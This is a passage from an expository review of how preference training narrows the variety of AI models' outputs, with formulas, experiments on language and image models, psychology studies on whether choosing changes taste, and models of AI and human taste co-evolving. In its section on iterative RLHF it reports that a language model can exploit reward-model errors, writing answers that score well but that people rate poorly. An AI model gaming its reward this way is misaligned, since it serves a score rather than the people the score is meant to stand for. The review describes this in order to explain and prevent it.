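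Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. A model that imitates a varied population well enough must therefore reproduce its variety. This is compatible with Think's large loss of variety, because Think had a much narrower set of examples to imitate. But the result is about supervised training and gives no reason to expect the same effect from collecting more preference comparisons.

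### When the loss does no harm

When a question has one right answer, variety among a model's answers may only reflect mistakes. If the right answer is 7, a model that used to answer 7, 7, 9 and 12 and now always answers 7 has lost diversity only by dropping wrong answers.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of loss by also measuring diversity among correct answers only. In a test of following format instructions, 83% of the lost diversity was still missing among correct answers. The share was 57 to 64% in mathematics, 38% in one programming test and under 10% in another. The rest of the loss came from the models making fewer mistakes. Even in the last test, a measure of program structure showed that Think's correct solutions had become rather uniform.

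A model that has fewer ways of reaching a right answer can still be at a disadvantage when it makes several attempts. On school mathematics problems, voting, or taking the most common of 16 answers, improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%. But Think had less room to improve, because it was right 93% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

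The base model's 16 stories amounted to 6.9 effectively different ones, and the fully trained models' to about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the fully trained models' stories in over 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred its stories only half the time. A fully trained model is therefore the better choice for getting one good story, but may not be for getting a hundred different ones.

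The loss is most worrying when reasonable people disagree about the answer. Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics. An average distance doesn't show which views have disappeared, so Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) counted topics instead in *Narrowing the Horizon*. They asked eight open model families for climate solutions, using 64 wordings of the request, and sorted the answers into 48 topics to see which became more or less prominent after training. They found that a model specialised in climate questions could preserve a broader range of topics.

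### Why preference training favours a few answers

Some of the narrowing follows from the mathematics of preference training. As the earlier example of an 80/20 preference showed, the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty exaggerates majorities when β is small. The version that Slocum and colleagues derive gives these shares of A for narrower majorities, again starting from an even split:

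| Share of choices for A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |

At the usual settings of β, shown in the last two columns, a small majority can make the alternative very rare. The same can happen to choices nobody cares much about, such as a character's name. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model with DPO and asked it for stories about a doctor, it often named the doctor Amelia.

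The formula predicts that a stronger penalty preserves more variety. Kirk and colleagues found the reverse with their summaries, where a stronger penalty made the model both worse and less varied. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that when models chose between two opposing answers, a weaker penalty made the favoured side more dominant, as the formula predicts. The formula may therefore be a better guide to which position a model takes than to how varied its prose is.

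#### A preference for typical text

The formula assumes that people prefer one answer to another, but they can do so even when both are equally good. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared equally correct answers and checked which ones a base model assigned a higher probability. According to Skobelev and colleagues, raters tended to favour the more probable text, which is called typicality bias. A reward model that fit the raters' choices perfectly would learn this bias too, because it is present in those choices.

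The bias compounds what is already common. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters' only preference is for typical text, so that r(y) = α log π₀(y), where α sets the strength of the bias. The best model under the KL penalty is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β).

If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. A 60/40 split becomes 69/31. Even a very weak bias can cause this shift. With these numbers, raters would choose the more typical answer only 51% of the time. Rare answers lose the largest share of their probability. If four answers start at 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the last one ends at 0.7%.

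In interactive evolution, an odd picture can survive because one user likes it. In preference fine-tuning, it would need to be liked enough to outweigh a general preference for the familiar, which lowers its reward. Because it is rare, it also starts with a low probability under the reference model.

#### A target with few answers

GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model settles on one good answer and misses the others, the training objective itself can be the cause, rather than a failure in training. Their paper's title calls KL-regularised reinforcement learning "designed to mode collapse". According to Skobelev and colleagues, the paper shows that, under common rewards and penalties, the model that best meets the objective can be one that concentrates on a narrow range of answers, whichever way round the KL divergence is measured.

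This follows from the formula for the usual penalty. Suppose the reference model writes A 20 times as often as B and both get the same reward. Training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so A stays 20 times as common whatever the value of β. With β = 0.1, B would need a reward about 0.3 higher than A's to become as common as A. If A's reward is 0.3 higher instead, A becomes about 400 times as common as B. A perfect training run would produce exactly these results, so better optimisation would not prevent them.

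Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at what happens on the way to the optimum. They analyse an idealised learner that maximises average reward and show that the balance between any two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Suppose A and B are equally good with a reward of 1, and C is bad with a reward of 0. If their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. But A's signal is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's is only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A pulls ahead simply because the learner tries it more often.

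In one of their tests, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one of several equally good end points in a grid. A KL penalty works against this drift, and at the optimum it would restore the reference model's five-to-three ratio between A and B. How much of the drift remains in a real language model depends on the penalty and the length of training.

### Can users ask for something else?

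A model that usually names the same fruit may still be able to name many others. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different answers, compared with 4 for the ordinary prompt. However, 44% of the answers were durian, and the top three fruits made up 84%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found that turning off Think's written reasoning made its answers less accurate on hard tasks but no more varied.

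Dierking and colleagues tested whether training also weakens a model's ability to follow such requests. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring personal independence and one favouring the group, and trained models to prefer one side. The models soon chose that side on almost all new questions. At first they could still take the other side when told to, but they did so less reliably as training continued. This happened with supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning.

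Most of the failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction, not because they refused to give it. Further training on recognising the two sides restored much of the ability and mostly left the default preference in place. The ability lasted longer when the models wrote in their own words instead of choosing an option, but it eventually declined there too.

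This test was deliberately extreme, since every comparison in the main experiments favoured the same side, whereas developers of commercial models train for many goals at once. It still shows that a narrow default can turn into a narrower ability, and that the two are separable.

### Image models and unconventional pictures

Developers of image models often use reward models to make pictures more attractive. A popular one, HPSv3, gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI images can score between 10 and 15. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, where they argue that a general standard of beauty can override what a user asks for.

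In one study, an AI model rewrote 300 ordinary image captions to request features that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image models tuned for aesthetics often produced conventionally attractive pictures anyway.

The reward model can score an attractive picture higher than one that follows the user's request. One request was for a noisy, badly lit picture without background detail. A picture that followed it scored 0.17, while an attractive picture generated from the original caption scored 11.56 against the same request. Training on such scores teaches an image model to make attractive pictures even when the user asks for something else.

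How HPSv3's developers chose their data probably contributes. Raters had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers kept only pairs of pictures with more than 95% agreement between raters. These filters remove careless ratings, but also most evidence of differences in taste. In Falahati's retraining loop, such differences kept a second favourite from disappearing.

Guo and colleagues tested whether models follow unusual requests. They didn't measure how varied the models' pictures are for ordinary requests, so their results don't give a figure for lost diversity comparable to those for language models. The results do suggest that asking for something different is less effective when the training reward gives low scores to what was requested.

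### One round and repeated rounds

Most of these measurements cover a single pass through the training stages. Whether the narrowing compounds over repeated rounds depends partly on the reference model. If developers always measure the KL penalty from the original model and people's preferences stay the same, another round of training aims at the same target as the first. But as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out, practical systems can use the previous round's model as the new reference. After t rounds, the target is then

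πₜ(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(t × r(y)/β).

Ten rounds at β = 1 are then equivalent to one round at β = 0.1, much as with retraining on curated samples. This calculation assumes a fixed and accurate reward. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of sampling and reference choice as poorly understood in theory.

*AIPO* (2024) found that dividing the same total number of comparisons into more rounds made training more stable and improved results, perhaps because each round used answers from the latest model. But the models also learned to write longer answers because these tended to win, and each round could make the answers longer still.

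Gauthier and colleagues explain how retraining the reward model can make such errors worse. Suppose a reward model overrates confident answers. The language model then writes more of them, and these answers become the training data for the next reward model. Fresh human comparisons should correct the mistake, but a reward model that is too simple to represent people's real preferences may fix one error by creating another. The language model then learns to exploit the new error, producing answers that score well but that people would rate poorly. Gauthier and colleagues call this "alignment collapse". It lowers quality but doesn't necessarily reduce variety.

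They trace the problem to short-sighted training. Standard methods treat the reward model as fixed, even though today's answers affect how it will score tomorrow's. Gauthier and colleagues add a second term to the reward:

effective reward = current score + effect of the answer on the reward model's later scores.

If the reward model overrates an answer, human feedback on that answer should bring its score down, so the second term is negative. The simplest estimate of this term is the answer's current score minus its score before the reward model's last update. If an answer's score has just dropped from 5 to 4, the estimate is −1, and the program adds a multiple of this to the answer's score. This steers the language model away from answers whose scores are falling.

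In a simulation with a known best answer, standard training moved towards that answer and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences, and a larger reward model often reduced the drift without any correction.

They then trained a small language model for 500 rounds, choosing the best of eight answers each time, and had an AI judge compare the results on 817 questions. The version that used the simple estimate won 242 comparisons against standard training and lost 201, with 374 ties. A version that could also consult the source of the preferences when choosing answers won 440 and lost 256.

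Neither experiment measured output diversity, so they don't show whether repeated preference training narrows language models as the formula predicts. In the second experiment, a frozen language model stood in for human raters, so the answers it rated could not change its preferences over the 500 rounds.

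## Does repeated choosing change what a person likes?

A human rater's preferences may change over time, whereas the model in Gauthier's experiment was frozen. Someone who picks among a machine's pictures every day could come to like a certain kind because they keep picking it, or just because they keep seeing it. Psychologists have studied both possibilities for over half a century, mostly with posters, snacks, faces and holiday destinations. Both effects seem to be real, but few experiments followed people beyond a single session.

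### The free-choice experiment

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, the chosen item's rating goes up and the rejected item's goes down, a change psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who has just turned down a poster with a beautiful sky can relieve the discomfort by deciding the sky is less beautiful than they first thought.

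For fifty years psychologists treated the spreading of ratings after a choice as evidence that choosing changes taste. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) proved that the spreading would appear even if taste never changed. They assumed only that ratings and choices both reflect what people like, and that ratings are slightly inaccurate.

A person might, by chance, rate two posters 6 out of 10 each when on most days they would give the first a 7 and the second a 5. If asked to choose, they will probably take the first poster, and if asked to rate both again, they will probably give about 7 and 5. The ratings are now two points further apart, although the person likes each poster as much as before.

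The same mistake can occur when researchers measure a second choice instead of a second rating. Suppose a child seems to like stickers A, B and C equally, picks A over B, and then has to choose between B and C. If the child prefers A to B, only three orders of preference are possible: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. C ranks above B in two of them, so children with fixed tastes should pick B about a third of the time. In one experiment of this kind, four-year-olds picked B 37% of the time. The researchers had expected 50% from children whose tastes stayed the same, so they concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less.

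To measure how much spreading comes from this source, Chen and Risen had students rank 15 art prints twice. One group chose between their 7th and 9th prints after the first ranking, and the other group made the same choice only after the second. A choice can't influence a ranking that came before it, so any spreading in the second group must have another cause. The spread is the number of places the chosen print rose plus the number the rejected print fell:

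| Average spread | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly. In the second, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Students had more to justify in the second experiment because they made fewer choices and expected to take home the print they picked.

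Records of what people click on have the same weakness. If a user picks watercolours for a month and then rates watercolours highly, the picks may only reflect a taste the user already had.

### Is there a real effect as well?

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed tastes and noisy ratings. The simulation reproduced both the spreading and a finding that had seemed to support dissonance theory, that hard choices spread the ratings more than easy ones. A hard choice reveals more about the person's preference because the first ratings left open which item they preferred.

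Izuma and Murayama then pooled four sets of results that had controlled for the problem. The effect, measured with Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.49 and no sign of publication bias. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average chooser above about 66% of the control group. So choosing does seem to change liking, but by clearly less than psychologists had thought.

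Some of the controlled studies used deception so that the choice could not reveal an existing preference. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed by too fast to read, but the screen showed only meaningless strings of letters for two milliseconds. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but not to those a computer had picked for them. Izuma and Murayama point out that the effect was significant only by a lenient test.

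Johansson et al. (2013) misled people about which of two faces they had chosen. In a second round, participants were more likely to choose the faces they had originally rejected, and at the end they also rated these faces as more attractive. This is hard to explain as a statistical artefact, because their original choices showed that they preferred the other faces.

The largest single test, *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), found no effect of choosing on later preferences. Participants first chose between a target lottery for a small sum of money and one that was obviously better or obviously worse, which let the researchers decide at random who would accept the target and who would reject it. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery with different odds and prizes. Among the 586 participants in the main analysis, those who had accepted the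 targets chose them again an average of 6.05 times out of 8, and those who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times.

It is unclear how much this matters for pictures. The first choice was so obvious that nobody needed to justify it, and a lottery's value is easy to work out from its odds and prizes. People may be less sure how much they like a picture, and they may take their earlier choice as a clue.

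There is also little evidence on how long the changes last. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), Tali Sharot and colleagues had people rate holiday destinations before making hypothetical choices, immediately afterwards, and again two and a half to three years later. They reported that the change persisted at the final rating. The study used 39 undergraduates and 80 destinations, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make*. Izuma and Murayama question the control condition because people made their choices three years later than in the main condition and may have chosen more or less carefully. They add that Sharot and colleagues did not report a significant difference between the two conditions at the later date.

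### From one choice to hundreds

In a selection loop, it also matters whether the effects of single choices add up and whether they carry over to things the person hasn't seen yet.

In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs, with each snack appearing seven times. The researchers assumed that every choice raised the value of the chosen snack and lowered the value of the other by the same fixed amount. The amount that best fitted the choices averaged $0.18. The updated values predicted people's choices and response times better than the original prices did.

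If the increases lasted, a snack that won all seven of its comparisons would gain $1.26, a very large shift on a $3 scale. But Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that the values may change with a passing state of mind. Someone who notices a craving for salt while looking at one pair will probably favour salty snacks for the next few pairs. When the same pair came up twice, people were more likely to repeat their choice if the two occasions were close together, as this explanation predicts. A user breeding pictures could therefore choose more and more consistently over an evening and return to their usual taste the next day.

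In *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, Hornsby and Love (2020) looked at the second question with about a thousand people. Each participant designed a cartoon robot by choosing its colours and textures, then saw a second robot built from the options they had rejected. Both robots then turned round to reveal random patterns on their backs. One pattern was only on the participant's robot, one only on the rejected robot, and one on both. When participants ranked the patterns, they tended to put their own robot's pattern first, the shared one second and the rejected robot's last. They moderately preferred their own robot's pattern to the rejected robot's, and slightly preferred it to the shared one.

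The program had assigned the patterns at random, and the participants had never chosen among them, so this result avoids Chen and Risen's objection. It suggests that choosing a picture for its subject might make a person like its brushwork a little more. However, the program also showed the second robot frowning and told participants that this robot disliked their design, so they may have been taking sides.

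Hornsby and Love explain the result with a model in which people like options that are close to an ideal point. The appeal of an option with attributes o₁, o₂ and so on is

a = −γ √(w₁(o₁ − p₁)² + w₂(o₂ − p₂)² + …),

where p is the ideal value of each attribute, w is the attention the person pays to it, and γ sets how decisive the person is. The probability of each choice then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with a as the score. After each choice, p and w shift so as to make the same choice more likely next time.

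If a program offers pictures at 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from abstract (0) to realistic (1), a person whose ideal is 0.5 has no preference between them. If the person happens to pick the realistic one and that moves their ideal to 0.51, the chance of picking the realistic one again is 55% when γ is 10. At an ideal of 0.6 it is 88%, and at 0.7 it is 98%. The person ends up with a strong preference that began with a random choice. When Hornsby and Love simulated 10,000 choices between two kinds of option, the simulated chooser developed a firm preference for one of them in much the same way.

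Hornsby and Love's model is the clearest account of how a loop could narrow one person's taste without any change in the AI model. They don't expect real people's tastes to narrow as much, because real options vary in many overlapping ways and events such as a shop running out of a favourite product push people to try something else. They do cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers who became more likely to repeat a purchase the more often they had already repeated it. That fits their model, but it may also reflect habit, or the fact that people who have bought something ten times are often those who liked it most to begin with.

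### Familiarity and boredom

A person may also come to like something just by seeing or hearing it often. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named this the mere-exposure effect in 1968, and researchers have since found it with drawings, photographs, music and nonsense words. One explanation is that familiar things are easier to process, and that people experience this ease as liking. Another is that people are wary of new things and relax once nothing bad has happened.

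The effect doesn't grow for ever. A meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking typically rises with repetition, levels off and then falls. The pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard. The simplest curve of this shape is

liking after n exposures = a + bn − cn²,

which peaks when n = b/2c. With invented values of b = 0.2 and c = 0.005 on a ten-point scale, liking would rise by 2 points over the first 20 exposures, return to its starting level after 40, and be 2.5 points below it after 50. Whether exposure makes someone like a style more or less could therefore depend on when the researcher asks.

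These experiments usually repeat the same item, while a selection loop shows new variants of it. The small differences between variants might delay boredom, or they might build less familiarity. Meta-analyses have found a larger effect when a session mixes different items than when it repeats one, so the effect could be weaker late in a breeding session, when everything on the screen looks alike. The effect also isn't universal. The magazine The Psychologist describes an experiment that failed to find it with faces, though the participants may have been reluctant to say they disliked someone's face.

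Satiation, the drop in liking after too much of something, works against narrowing. A user who is sick of watercolours will pick an oil painting if the system offers one, and in this respect resembles novelty search. Breeding programs that add random new images may still offer oil paintings. A fine-tuned model that almost never produces them may leave a bored user choosing among watercolours, and the developers will then read those choices as continuing demand for watercolours.

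Satiation can also be short-lived. Someone who has eaten a lot of chocolate wants something salty, but will probably want chocolate again tomorrow. A researcher who tests people at the end of a long session could mistake temporary satiation for a lasting dislike, or miss a growing fondness hidden by it.

### Can choosing widen taste?

Some people hope interactive evolution can train a person's artistic sensibility. This is plausible, because a person who breeds pictures comes across kinds they would never have searched for and has to look closely to tell 15 similar candidates apart. Stanley, for example, wanted more alien faces and ended up with a car he liked. Hornsby and Love's model also allows for a change in taste, since a chance pick from an unfamiliar style would move the person's ideal towards it.

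Learning to see more differences between pictures could lead people to like more of them, but it could just as well make them fussier, so that they reject pictures they used to enjoy.

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compares how well 50 professional artists and 49 other people wrote prompts for an image generator and picked the best of the four pictures it returned. One task was to copy a reference picture, and the other was to get as far away from it as possible. The artists did better at both. However, they had worked in the visual arts for 22 years on average, and the experiment took about 18 minutes, so they already had their skill when it began. The researchers also didn't measure what either group liked before and after the experiment.

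A researcher could test whether breeding pictures broadens or narrows taste by randomly assigning beginners to several weeks of it or to some other activity, then comparing the range of art each group enjoys.

### Taste, opinion and the "AI-made" label

Experiments with AI-made work raise a further difficulty, because people react to where a work comes from as well as to the work itself. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-made, and also named a favourite. Of the 9,152 who judged their own favourite, 76.6% thought a human had made it, compared with 54.6% when other people judged the same pictures. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, people were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite.

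People may enjoy a picture more when they think a person made it, or they may assume a person made it because it moves them. In a poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. They were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess a human for each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, even though they rated the AI's poems higher on average.

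People's stated opinion of AI art in general is also a poor guide to which pictures they like. Among those with the most negative opinion, 47% still chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the most positive opinion. Growing hostility to AI art in a survey would therefore not show that people had stopped liking the pictures.

Chen and colleagues cite research in which people rated an image without knowing its origin, then rated it lower after learning that an AI had made it. Their ratings changed because they had new information, not because their taste had changed. The same problem can arise even if nobody mentions the origin, because people who spend a month with an image generator may get better at recognising its work. Their ratings of AI-made pictures could fall for that reason alone.

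Opinions and habits can also change separately from taste. In a second experiment by Hornsby and Love, 953 Americans voted for one of two fictional candidates on the basis of trivia, such as whether the candidate preferred cats or dogs. The program then randomly assigned the candidates opposing positions on abortion, immigration or trade. On a scale from 1 to 100, median agreement with the right-wing position was 56 among participants whose chosen candidate held it and 39 among those whose candidate held the left-wing one. The participants were stating an opinion, perhaps partly out of loyalty, so the result is weak evidence about taste in pictures or prose. Similarly, someone who works with a chatbot all day may pick up its phrases without enjoying them, just as people pick up office jargon they dislike.

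### How steady are people's ratings?

To detect a lasting change in taste, a researcher needs to know how much a person's ratings vary when nothing has been done to change them. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. An AI system learned each person's taste from an interview and most of these ratings, then predicted the ratings of 45 photographs it hadn't used, with an average error of about 0.55 points. When the participants rated the same 45 photographs again more than two weeks later, their new ratings differed from their old ones by more than the AI's predictions had.

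Abe and colleagues conclude that people's aesthetic values fluctuate considerably over time. That may be true, but ordinary rating noise could produce the same result. Suppose each rating is a person's true liking, which never changes, plus a random error. A perfect predictor of the true liking would miss a rating only by that rating's error. Two ratings by the same person would differ by the gap between two errors, which is about 1.4 times as large on average if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. So a good predictor can come closer to a person's first rating than their own second rating does, even if their taste is stable.

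At the start of the second session, before rating the 45 photographs again, each participant studied the ratings and interviews of five other people and predicted how each of them would rate the same photographs. Participants had therefore seen the photographs several more times and thought hard about other people's tastes, and either could have changed their second ratings.

Whatever the cause, the finding shows that a before-and-after study could easily mislead without a comparison group. Suppose a researcher asks someone to re-rate, a month later, only the photographs they first rated 5. Some of those 5s were flukes, so the average will fall even if the person's taste hasn't changed, and they will seem to have tired of their favourites. Averaging also doesn't help when measuring how spread out one person's ratings are, because noise makes the ratings more spread out than the person's actual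 preferences.

### What would show that taste had narrowed?

A convincing test would have people rate a varied set of pictures, never use those pictures in the loop, and have people rate them again several weeks after they last used the system. The set would need several pictures in each of many styles, from human and AI sources, with their origins hidden both times. To avoid Chen and Risen's problem, the researcher would also have to randomly assign the style each person's program favoured. Otherwise, people would steer the program towards styles they already liked.

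There should be three groups. One group breeds or chooses pictures for a few weeks. Each member of the second group sees exactly the pictures that someone in the first group saw, but makes no choices. The third group only does the ratings. Here are some invented results, as average changes on a ten-point scale:

| Group | Favoured style | All other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Chose pictures | +0.6 | −0.4 |
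| Saw the same pictures without choosing | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Only rated | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Compared with the last row, which shows what happens without the loop, seeing the pictures raised liking for the favoured style by 0.3 points and didn't change liking for the others. Choosing raised liking for the favoured style by another 0.2 points and lowered liking for the others by 0.3 points. Only that drop is clear evidence of narrowing. If people had come to like the favoured style more and the others as much as before, their taste would have shifted, or widened if they had disliked the favoured style at first.

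The study would have to be fairly large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups requires roughly 16/d² people in each, where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. That is about 100 people per group for the effect that Enisman and colleagues found, and nearly 240 for Izuma and Murayama's lower estimate. The effect on pictures that people never chose between could well be smaller than either.

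None of the experiments described here meets this standard. The free-choice studies measure liking for the items people chose between, so they can't show whether taste in general narrowed. Sharot and colleagues retested people up to three years later, but the choices, among holiday destinations, were hypothetical. Hornsby and Love tested people on patterns they had not seen before, but only moments after the choice and without a rating beforehand. Abe and colleagues had people rate the same photographs twice, weeks apart, but the participants did not use a selection loop in between.

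## Do models and human taste narrow together?

Joint narrowing requires the AI model and people's taste to change at the same time. The proofs about retraining on people's choices assume that taste never changes, and the psychologists' experiments on liking had no AI model that learned from the choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how joint narrowing could happen when the AI model and the chooser's taste each respond to the other. There is much less evidence that it does happen, because most studies of real users measure what people write with AI, and that can become more uniform while their taste stays the same.

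### A loop with a drifting taste

Wei and colleagues describe each output x by a list of features, φ(x), and the chooser's taste by another list, w, of the same length. A picture's features could be how much it looks like an airplane, a cat and so on. To get the reward r(x), they multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add the results, so a picture scores well if it is strong in the features the chooser likes. People choose as in Ferbach's loop, except that Wei and colleagues multiply the reward by a number τ, the sharpness of choice. With a higher τ, the chooser picks the best-liked candidate more reliably.

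Each round has two steps. First, the developers retrain the model on a mixture of reference data and people's picks:

p′(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) p(x) H(x).

Here α is the fraction of reference data and p_ref(x) is the share of x within it. H(x) is again the chance that x wins compared with an average candidate. Then the chooser's taste moves towards the average output of the new model:

w′ = (1 − d) w + d φ̄(p′),

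where φ̄(p′) is the average of the outputs' feature lists and d is the drift rate. If d is 0.1, the new taste is nine parts old taste and one part average output.

The second rule updates taste using what the model produces, whether or not the chooser picked it, so taste changes through exposure rather than the act of choosing. The rule also leaves out boredom, which would push taste away from whatever is common.

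### How exposure can reverse a preference

Suppose a model makes two outputs, A and B, which have no features in common. The chooser's taste is then one number for A and one for B, and only the difference between them (A minus B) affects the choices. The chooser compares two candidates at a time, the sharpness is 1, the drift rate is 0.1, and there is no reference data.

The gap starts at −0.1, so the chooser slightly prefers B and picks it in 52.5% of comparisons with A. But the model makes A 70% of the time. After the first round, selection has reduced A's share to 69%. Exposure changes the gap to

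0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × (0.69 − 0.31) ≈ −0.05.

The same two steps, repeated, give these results:

| Round | A's share | Gap in taste | A's share if taste were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | −0.10 | 70% |
| 1 | 69% | −0.05 | 69% |
| 2 | 68% | −0.01 | 68% |
| 3 | 68% | +0.03 | 67% |
| 10 | 77% | +0.25 | 59% |
| 20 | 97% | +0.62 | 46% |

The chooser prefers B at the start but A by the third round. B loses because exposure changes the chooser's taste faster than selection changes the model. If the chooser's taste stayed fixed, B would catch up with A after about 17 rounds and then dominate.

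The model ends up with one output whether or not the chooser's taste drifts, but drift changes which output wins and strengthens the preference for it. The preference gap between A and B eventually approaches 1, at which point the chooser would pick A over B 73% of the time if the model still produced B. If a developer asked for feedback in round 20, the chooser would say that the model mostly makes what they like, which would be true only because their taste had changed.

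The outcome depends on the starting point and the drift rate. If A starts at 60%, taste still flips, taking five rounds, but B wins if A starts at 55%. B also wins if A starts at 70% and the drift rate is 0.01, because selection makes B common before taste has moved far. Wei and colleagues chose their drift rates without measuring any in people, so the example doesn't show which outcome is more likely in practice.

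### Lock-in and the proof about reference data

Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, the loop has an equilibrium for every output in which the model makes only that output and the chooser's taste matches it exactly. They also prove that the loop will reach this state, which they call "winner lock-in", if one output starts with a large enough advantage.

The theorem requires a very large initial advantage. In the example with A and B, A would need to start with more than 95% of the output, and the chooser's taste would need to start close to a pure preference for A. The theorem therefore shows that lock-in is stable once it has nearly happened. The flip from B to A starts far outside that range and follows from applying the two update rules step by step.

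An even split between A and B, with no preference for either, is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because any small difference grows. The exception is outputs with identical features, which can coexist because the chooser can't tell them apart, just as exact ties can when taste is fixed.

Enough reference data changes the result. The loop then has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point. The proof requires that

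(1 − α)(L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2 exp(2τ)(2 + exp(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ exp(4τ). L_p limits how much a difference between two versions of the model can grow in one round of selection, and L_w limits how much a difference in taste can change the next model. If the condition holds, any two starting points get closer together in every round, by a suitable measure of distance, so they must end in the same place.

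This condition is extremely strict. At a sharpness of 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so the reference data must make up more than 99.7% of the training data. At a sharpness of 5, which Wei and colleagues used in most of their experiments, people's picks could make up at most about one in ten billion training examples.

This is because the two limits allow for the worst possible case. In the example with A and B, the equilibria are easy to calculate directly. If the reference data are split evenly, any share of reference data above 20% makes an even split the only equilibrium. At 10%, there are two stable outcomes, about 87% A or about 87% B, depending on the starting point. The proof therefore shows that reference data can stop early leads from determining the result, but not how much reference data a developer needs.

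### Experiments with simulated users

Wei and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes that Ferbach's group also used. In each round an image model generated 10,000 pictures and a program selected 5,000 of them for training. The experiment used a list of ten numbers, one for each class, in place of a human user, and the program updated the list with the drift rule.

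When the simulated taste began as a preference for airplanes alone, airplanes rose from about 10% of the model's pictures to over 95% in 20 rounds. When it began as a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. Reference data, drawn evenly from real CIFAR-10 photographs, prevented this when it made up 90% of each round's training data. All ten classes then stayed close to their original shares, whichever class the user preferred. With 50% reference data, airplanes settled at around half of the output.

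These runs are weak evidence about drifting taste, because the drift rate was only 0.01. After 20 rounds, the original taste still made up about 82% of the current one. The model also started out balanced, so its early outputs were not skewed toward anything that could pull taste away from airplanes. The results are therefore close to what a fixed taste would have produced.

When the simulated taste drifted faster, at a rate of 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly. The model's first outputs were balanced, so taste became more balanced too, and selection weakened. As airplanes became more common, taste swung back towards them and the narrowing sped up. Exposure to a model's outputs can therefore delay narrowing if they are varied, or determine what comes to dominate if they are lopsided.

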